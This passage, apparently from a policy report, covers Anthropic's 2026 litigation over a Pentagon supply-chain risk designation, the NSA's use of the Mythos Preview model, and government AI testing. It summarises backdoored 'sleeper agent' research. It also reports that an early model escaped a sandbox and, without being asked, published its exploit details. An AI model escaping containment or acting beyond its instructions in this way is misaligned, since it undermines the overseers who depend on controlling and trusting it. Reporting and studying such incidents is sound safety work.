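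Both laws require the agency head to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under Section 3252, the Pentagon must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered. Section 4713 gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before a decision, although the agency can delay both steps if there is an urgent security interest.

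### The first rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, so the block remained in effect.

On April 8, however, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. In the decision, quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. Together, the two orders left Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

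### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation, a warning Michael had given in a sworn statement in March. Anthropic had answered with evidence that it cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the model doesn't change by itself. Updating it requires installing a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government didn't contest this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, and they conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

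The remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, and that punishing the company for such speech violated the First Amendment. Her best evidence was a memorandum in which Michael attributed the rising risk both to Anthropic's contract demands and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin added that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the government vetted the company and praised its work.

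Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving no warning. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic its reasoning first, the company could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the designation. The designation also failed under Section 3252. Lin read that law as aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its position openly in contract talks. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. The department had not recorded which milder measures it considered.

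Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts by ordinary means. After the ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25. Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from doing certain things. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin discussed only one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and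 Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that training a model to refuse requests fits those words whatever the motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about remote access by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version and the military can't keep using models "trapped in amber". He had likewise told Anthropic's lawyer at the May hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

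Katsas found that any failure to give Anthropic notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen Henderson, who in May had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby terms in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She described the choice facing whoever replaced Anthropic as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated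 a national security threat".

Katsas has a fair textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and the change should mean something. So he could say he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But "any person" settles only who can pose a risk and leaves open the meaning of "manipulate", which on Katsas's reading covers almost any developer that trains a model to refuse a request, as all the major ones do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

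The two courts are harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, which the company had done for years without trouble. Lin considered whether it had punished Anthropic for publicizing this dispute, and she had a memorandum that listed the publicity as a reason. The Pentagon could well have had both motives. In a retaliation case, the government then has to show that it would have done the same without the speech. The Pentagon probably would have ended the contract anyway, but it is much less clear that it would have applied the supply-chain risk label, which Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes as typically reserved for companies from countries the United States views as adversaries.

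### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

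### How good each side's case is

The government's best argument is that a military that relies on a model needs to know it will work when ordered to, and nobody can yet read a model's future behaviour from its parameters. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. Testing helps but can miss things. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A supplier could plausibly train a model to refuse some tasks and hide this from the military, and Anthropic had said publicly that it wouldn't support certain missions.

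Any supplier could train a hidden refusal into its next model, and signing an "all lawful purposes" clause would not make that harder. The government came close to admitting this in California, where it said that it feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If the danger exists regardless of those rights, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing. The clause protects the Pentagon from open refusals, which the Pentagon can also handle by buying from another supplier.

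Anthropic's case is strongest on this point. It stated its limits in advance and offered more than once to help move the department to another vendor. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it. Neither the threat to use the Defense Production Act nor Michael's email of March 4 suggests that officials really feared sabotage. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from retired military leaders and from employees of OpenAI and Google, and one supported the government. The count doesn't prove Anthropic right, but the retired leaders at least had no obvious interest in weakening the military.

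The Pentagon can't exclude Claude just by declining to buy it from Anthropic, because it buys much of its AI inside other companies' products. If Palantir builds Claude into military software, cancelling Anthropic's own contract doesn't remove it. The government made this argument in court, and Lin rejected it because Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned the problem and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. A contract term barring suppliers from using Claude in military products would have solved the problem without calling Anthropic a security threat. Katsas thought the secretary could choose "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every contractor's use. That may be sensible management, but it leaves the requirement to consider milder measures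 with almost no effect.

### Which danger the exclusion addresses

The designation addresses dependence on a supplier, one of the three dangers that officials call AI risk. It does nothing about hostile use, because the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude doesn't change how easily spies and criminals can use it.

The exclusion also does little about unreliable behaviour. Michael mentioned "drift", in which a model's performance gets worse over time, but deployed versions of Claude don't change. Hegseth raised no concern about Claude's safety or security at the February meeting. Anthropic itself cited unreliability when it said Claude wasn't ready to control weapons. Removing Claude doesn't fix that problem, and a replacement without a limit on such use could make it worse if commanders give it a task it can't do safely.

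The exclusion is only a partial remedy even for the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies, because it shifts reliance from Anthropic to the other suppliers, whose models are just as opaque. Buying from several suppliers, as the Pentagon already does, reduces dependence more and doesn't require calling any company a supply-chain risk.

### What it cost agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Lin's March injunction lifted the legal pressure on these agencies. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it.

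Defence contractors, which had more at stake, began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked to drop it. Trade associations told Lin of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and of companies that did not know what to do with products containing work Claude had helped produce. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government responded that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

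Replacing a model takes time because developers write instructions around how one model behaves, connect it to databases and other tools, and build tests for its typical mistakes. Another model may need different instructions and make different mistakes. For military use, the department and cloud companies also have to test the replacement on realistic tasks and approve it. Contractors can make the switch. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, less than the nearly seven months ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil after its announcement.

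The Air Force ran into this problem when it told contractors in a mid-July letter to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, 180 days after the chief information officer's March 5 memorandum. Within a month the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now. Neither court ruled on a designation in between, so the likelier explanation for the reversal is that removing Claude on schedule would have disrupted work the Air Force needed, though no official has confirmed this publicly.

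Contractors then received contradictory signals for several weeks. Lin set aside one designation on August 27. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that on September 3 Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry. He was right about the other designation, which Lin had no power to review. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might do that even for work that no designation covers, because tracking where Claude is allowed can cost more than dropping it.

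### What rival suppliers agreed to

Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms in January, before the break with Anthropic, but the designation showed suppliers what could happen if they refused. OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His judgment deserves less weight because OpenAI had just taken his company's place, but OpenAI itself soon began amending the deal. Google accepted reportedly looser terms in April, and Trump's June memorandum then included a clause on terminating contracts that made refusal harder still.

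Anthropic's refusal didn't preserve its two limits in military contracts. The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from the other suppliers. The main remaining barriers to those suppliers allowing mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are the law, the department's own policy and whatever each company trains into its models. Katsas called such training manipulation, and under his ruling a supplier that trains its next model to refuse this work, even openly, now risks the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns of new uncertainty for contractors. The Pentagon may also be worse off, because a company that knows its model is unreliable at some task now has a reason not to disclose it.

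## The National Security Agency's use of Mythos during the ban

On April 7, 2026, five weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. By April 19, according to press reports, the NSA was using it, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. Civilian agencies, which were legally free to deal with Anthropic, were still waiting for White House guidance in June.

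### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, the company used it to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

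Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete break-in. A company would normally handle such a danger with filters, but Anthropic had none good enough to tell a defender's request from an attacker's, so safety depended on who got access. Anthropic said in the model's system card, the technical report published with it, that it monitored requests for signs of misuse but didn't block them, so that trusted defenders could use the model fully.

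Access to Mythos came through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The project also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic moved the participants into a wider programme with three levels of access. The restrictions did not stop unauthorised users from reaching Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

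### How well it could hack

Anthropic tested its models' ability to exploit bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed the underlying bugs in the next version. Anthropic then gave its models 50 categories of these crashes, with five attempts at each, and asked for an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had originally built exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times.

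That is a large jump, but the test was easier than attacking a real browser. The model started from known crashes, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code once it runs. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

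Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but failed on a second network built around industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the version Glasswing participants received completed the attack on the second network in three of ten attempts.

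The British networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find on AI hacking. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between the two models. Some commentators had called them equal based on an early version of Mythos or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

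The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. No public benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to distinguish the best models, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

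Mozilla's figures have a similar problem. A scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos identified 271 flaws in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The two scans covered different versions, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which still saves defenders a lot of work.

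Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but its gain in finding them is unclear. This makes it more valuable to the NSA than to most Glasswing participants, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks and needs working exploits to do so. A software company needs to find and fix its own flaws, and an exploit is useful to it mainly as proof that a flaw is real.

The NSA also had a reason to be careful with the model. During Anthropic's testing, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic said all the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that predated some of its most effective training. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also probably its riskiest, because people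 would give it harder work and watch it less closely. Mistakes could be especially damaging if an agency ran the model on classified networks.

### The White House talks

Anthropic was already discussing Mythos with American officials when it announced the model. By mid-April, the White House and the company were negotiating the terms on which agencies could use it. An administration official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon.

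On April 17, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei. One worry was that hackers could use models like Mythos against the financial system, which Bessent's department helps to protect. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quoted a Trump adviser as saying the matter had reached Wiles because "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the government's other dealings with Anthropic, and both called the meeting productive. Trump told reporters he had "no idea" about the meeting, according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*.

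Some officials resented the thaw. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic did benefit from the model's reputation, which made the company very hard for others to ignore despite the Pentagon's ban. But the British tests suggest that the warnings had substance, and the same official accepted that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model".

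### The NSA's access and its terms

Two days after the meeting, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two sources. One of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. One source also said that the NSA was among the Glasswing participants that Anthropic had not named. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* could not immediately verify the story, but later reporting supported it. In June, Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cited an official who said that intelligence agencies had tested government systems with Mythos through Glasswing.

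The legal basis for this is uncertain, and Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) calls the situation "legally murky". The designation that remained in force restricts what the Pentagon buys. Anthropic was covering the cost of much of the Glasswing participants' use, so an agency lawyer could perhaps have argued that the NSA wasn't buying anything. The Pentagon's chief information officer had also ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline was still months away, but it was odd to adopt a new Anthropic model when the company's products were due to be removed.

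By late May, the NSA and Anthropic were finalising a contract that Wiles had personally approved, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The draft barred the model from processing Americans' data. It reportedly left out the "any lawful use" clause that had caused Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon to fail, and the White House wanted to use the draft as a template for agreements with other companies.

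These terms restricted surveillance at least as much as Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to. Anthropic's original limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, while a ban on processing Americans' data, read literally, would cover a single email. The NSA could accept this ban more easily than the rest of the Pentagon could, because its main job is foreign intelligence and the law already restricts what it does with Americans' communications. The ban may still be hard to apply, because foreign collection picks up messages to and from Americans, and analysts often can't tell which files contain those messages without first processing the files.

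The contract also weakens the Pentagon's case for the designation. Both supply-chain laws require a finding that no milder measure is reasonably available, yet the White House had approved a negotiated contract for one of the department's most sensitive agencies. The government's lawyers in California said they feared that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model. Such a model would be at least as dangerous at the NSA as anywhere else, which weakens any argument that the NSA's experts can manage a risk that the whole military can't.

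Anthropic's bargaining power came partly from a chip shortage. The Decoder reported that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips, which current models from OpenAI and other companies needed, while Mythos could run on older ones. This supposedly made Mythos the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. The advantage may be temporary, because the White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to a vote in Congress.

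In early June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency was using the model in offensive operations. Mythos could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which adds that the engineers' role in any live operations is unclear. The reporting relies on anonymous sources, and Small Wars Journal describes the offensive use as unconfirmed.

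If the report is right, the NSA was not breaking Anthropic's rules, since the company's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a way to use the model's abilities for defence, and an agency that keeps some flaws secret so it can exploit them has a different interest from the companies trying to patch them.

Other parts of the Pentagon wanted similar tools. Gizmodo's *Pentagon reportedly plans to adopt and weaponize latest cyber-capable AI models* describes a task force, first reported by Politico, that would study how to deploy leading models safely "in all aspects of its missions", including on systems that hold some of the intelligence agencies' most sensitive secrets.

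### Whether losing Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament"

Officials who wanted to keep Mythos argued that losing it would be "unilateral disarmament", a term from debates about nuclear weapons for giving up your own while your enemy keeps theirs. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the successor model, Mythos 5, because of an export control.

The argument is strong when applied to defence. The flaws in classified systems exist whether or not the NSA looks for them, and Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the NSA gave up its best tool, it would lose some of the short time it has to find those flaws before others can.

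The argument is less convincing when applied to Mythos in particular, because other American companies sell capable models. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was only about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were asking the government to lift its restrictions, and many of them regularly used other models for this work. The chip shortage is a better reason to call Mythos irreplaceable, because it explains why the NSA couldn't simply switch its classified work to another supplier.

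The argument also supports Hegseth's concern about dependence. If losing one company's model would disarm the country's main signals intelligence agency, the country depends heavily on that company, as the Pentagon feared. Hegseth wanted to remove the company as a supplier, while the NSA's supporters wanted to secure access to its model.

### Senator Warner's claim

At a Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare headquarters.

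The Economist quoted the remark on June 14. About a week later it spread across social media as a story that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. The Economist's defence editor then posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* recounts that the official described the work as part of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* also called the story of an outside breach false. On June 23, an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to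 exploit them in that time.

The correction rules out a break-in at the NSA by a rogue model or a foreign hacker. It doesn't show that Warner's own statement was wrong, because red teams do break into systems, and the event could have been both an exercise and a break-in. The key question is whether Mythos only found the flaws or also used them. An anonymous official's account of this conflicts with Warner's, which is second-hand and based on what a general told him. Warner may well have blurred the distinction between finding and using flaws, but officials also have a reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks. The NSA declined to comment.

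Mythos probably found real flaws in some classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The public evidence doesn't establish that it took control of any of them, or that the affected systems amounted to "almost all". It also doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how much the testers helped, or how long a good human team would have taken without the model.

The threat implied by the NSA's test also depends on where the model started. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a red team that begins inside one skips a foreign attacker's hardest step, getting in. The British institute's result likewise applied only to attackers who already had access. But a spy or a careless contractor can provide that access, and the attacker could then work as quickly as the NSA's testers did.

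### The civilian agencies' wait for guidance

After Judge Lin's injunction in March, few legal barriers kept civilian agencies from using Mythos, and many wanted to use it. The Energy and Treasury departments, for example, could use it to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the government's main civilian cyber defence agency, and security teams at power plants and banks look to it for warnings and advice. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. But Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA didn't have the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The administration had spent a year shrinking CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its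 budget. It is unclear whether these cuts were one reason for CISA's lack of access.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury were negotiating for civilian access in April. But *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 10 that the White House was still silent while agencies pressed for new AI tools. Officials may have hesitated because the court's protection was only temporary. The president had personally denounced Anthropic, the government was appealing, and a manager who adopted the model might soon have had to remove it.

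The NSA had its own specialists to run the model, an early place in Glasswing and eventually the personal approval of the president's chief of staff. Most civilian agencies had none of these and depended on guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. Some of the companies those agencies protect didn't have to wait for the government. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, so at least one large bank had Mythos while CISA did not.

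## The June 2026 testing order and the contest between NSA and CAISI

Anthropic decided by itself that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and chose the first companies to use it. Many officials thought the government should have a say in such decisions, but they disagreed about which part of it should. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been examining unreleased models since 2024. On June 2, 2026, Trump instead told the director of the NSA to use a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking ability.

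### A small office with a long record

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

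Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that he wanted it to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It released most of its work as CAISI.

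NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden behaviour in foreign systems. It says the centre will also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because the centre both tests American products and promotes them, it has some reason to go easy on them.

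The testing continued under the new name. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test even if it is a skilled hacker, and anyone who later gets around the refusals can use all of that skill.

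CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which lets specialists from across the government join evaluations and comment on them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Intelligence agencies could therefore already take part in these tests before the June order, but Commerce was in charge.

The centre does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job in April after four days because of his ties to the company, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director and still held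 both jobs in early November.

### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, is the source of its estimate that China's best model was eight months behind. CAISI could test the model without DeepSeek's help because its parameters are public. It ran the model on cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to make sure that nothing was wrong with the set-up. Then it compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks in five fields. It gave every model the same software for working as an agent and the same limits on how much text it could process. These are seven of the nine results:

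| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
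| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 came close to the American models on well-known public tests but fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose questions are not public. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. But that can't fully explain the gap, because DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from public challenges.

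On CAISI's overall scale of ability, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's (3^(460/200)). If GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving a task (odds of 4 to 1), the formula gives DeepSeek V4 about a 24% chance.

A single overall score does not show how models compare on individual tests. Opus 4.6 scored 999 overall, well above DeepSeek V4, but DeepSeek V4 beat it at competition mathematics and on one of the science tests. The hacking figure of 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only a subset of the 285 challenges and used the formula to fill in the rest. This weakens the figure that matters most for national security, but readers know about the problem because CAISI published its method.

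CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The hacking challenges are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to recover a hidden piece of text. A high score doesn't show that a model could get through a defended network, let alone a classified one. Someone has to judge how well the scores predict success in real attacks, which is the best reason to involve people who attack real networks for a living.

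### Spy agencies against Commerce

Three days after announcing its new agreements, CAISI took the announcement off its website. Lawfare reports that the Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the following Monday, the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page.

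The Post published a likely reason that same Monday. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that the administration was "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials were resisting. Supporters argued that if a model could find and exploit flaws by itself, intelligence agencies should test it before release, rather than a civilian standards body.

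Officials also disagreed over whether testing should be mandatory. One of the Post's sources, quoted by MEXC, said some people in the intelligence community "think it needs to be mandatory". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the administration was "re-litigating everything on AI policy right now".

Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, but that Commerce should have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

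The split wasn't strictly between departments. According to The Information, as relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official later said that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI. If this is right, Cairncross was helping to run CAISI at about the time his office proposed a rival to it.

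### The draft that Trump pulled

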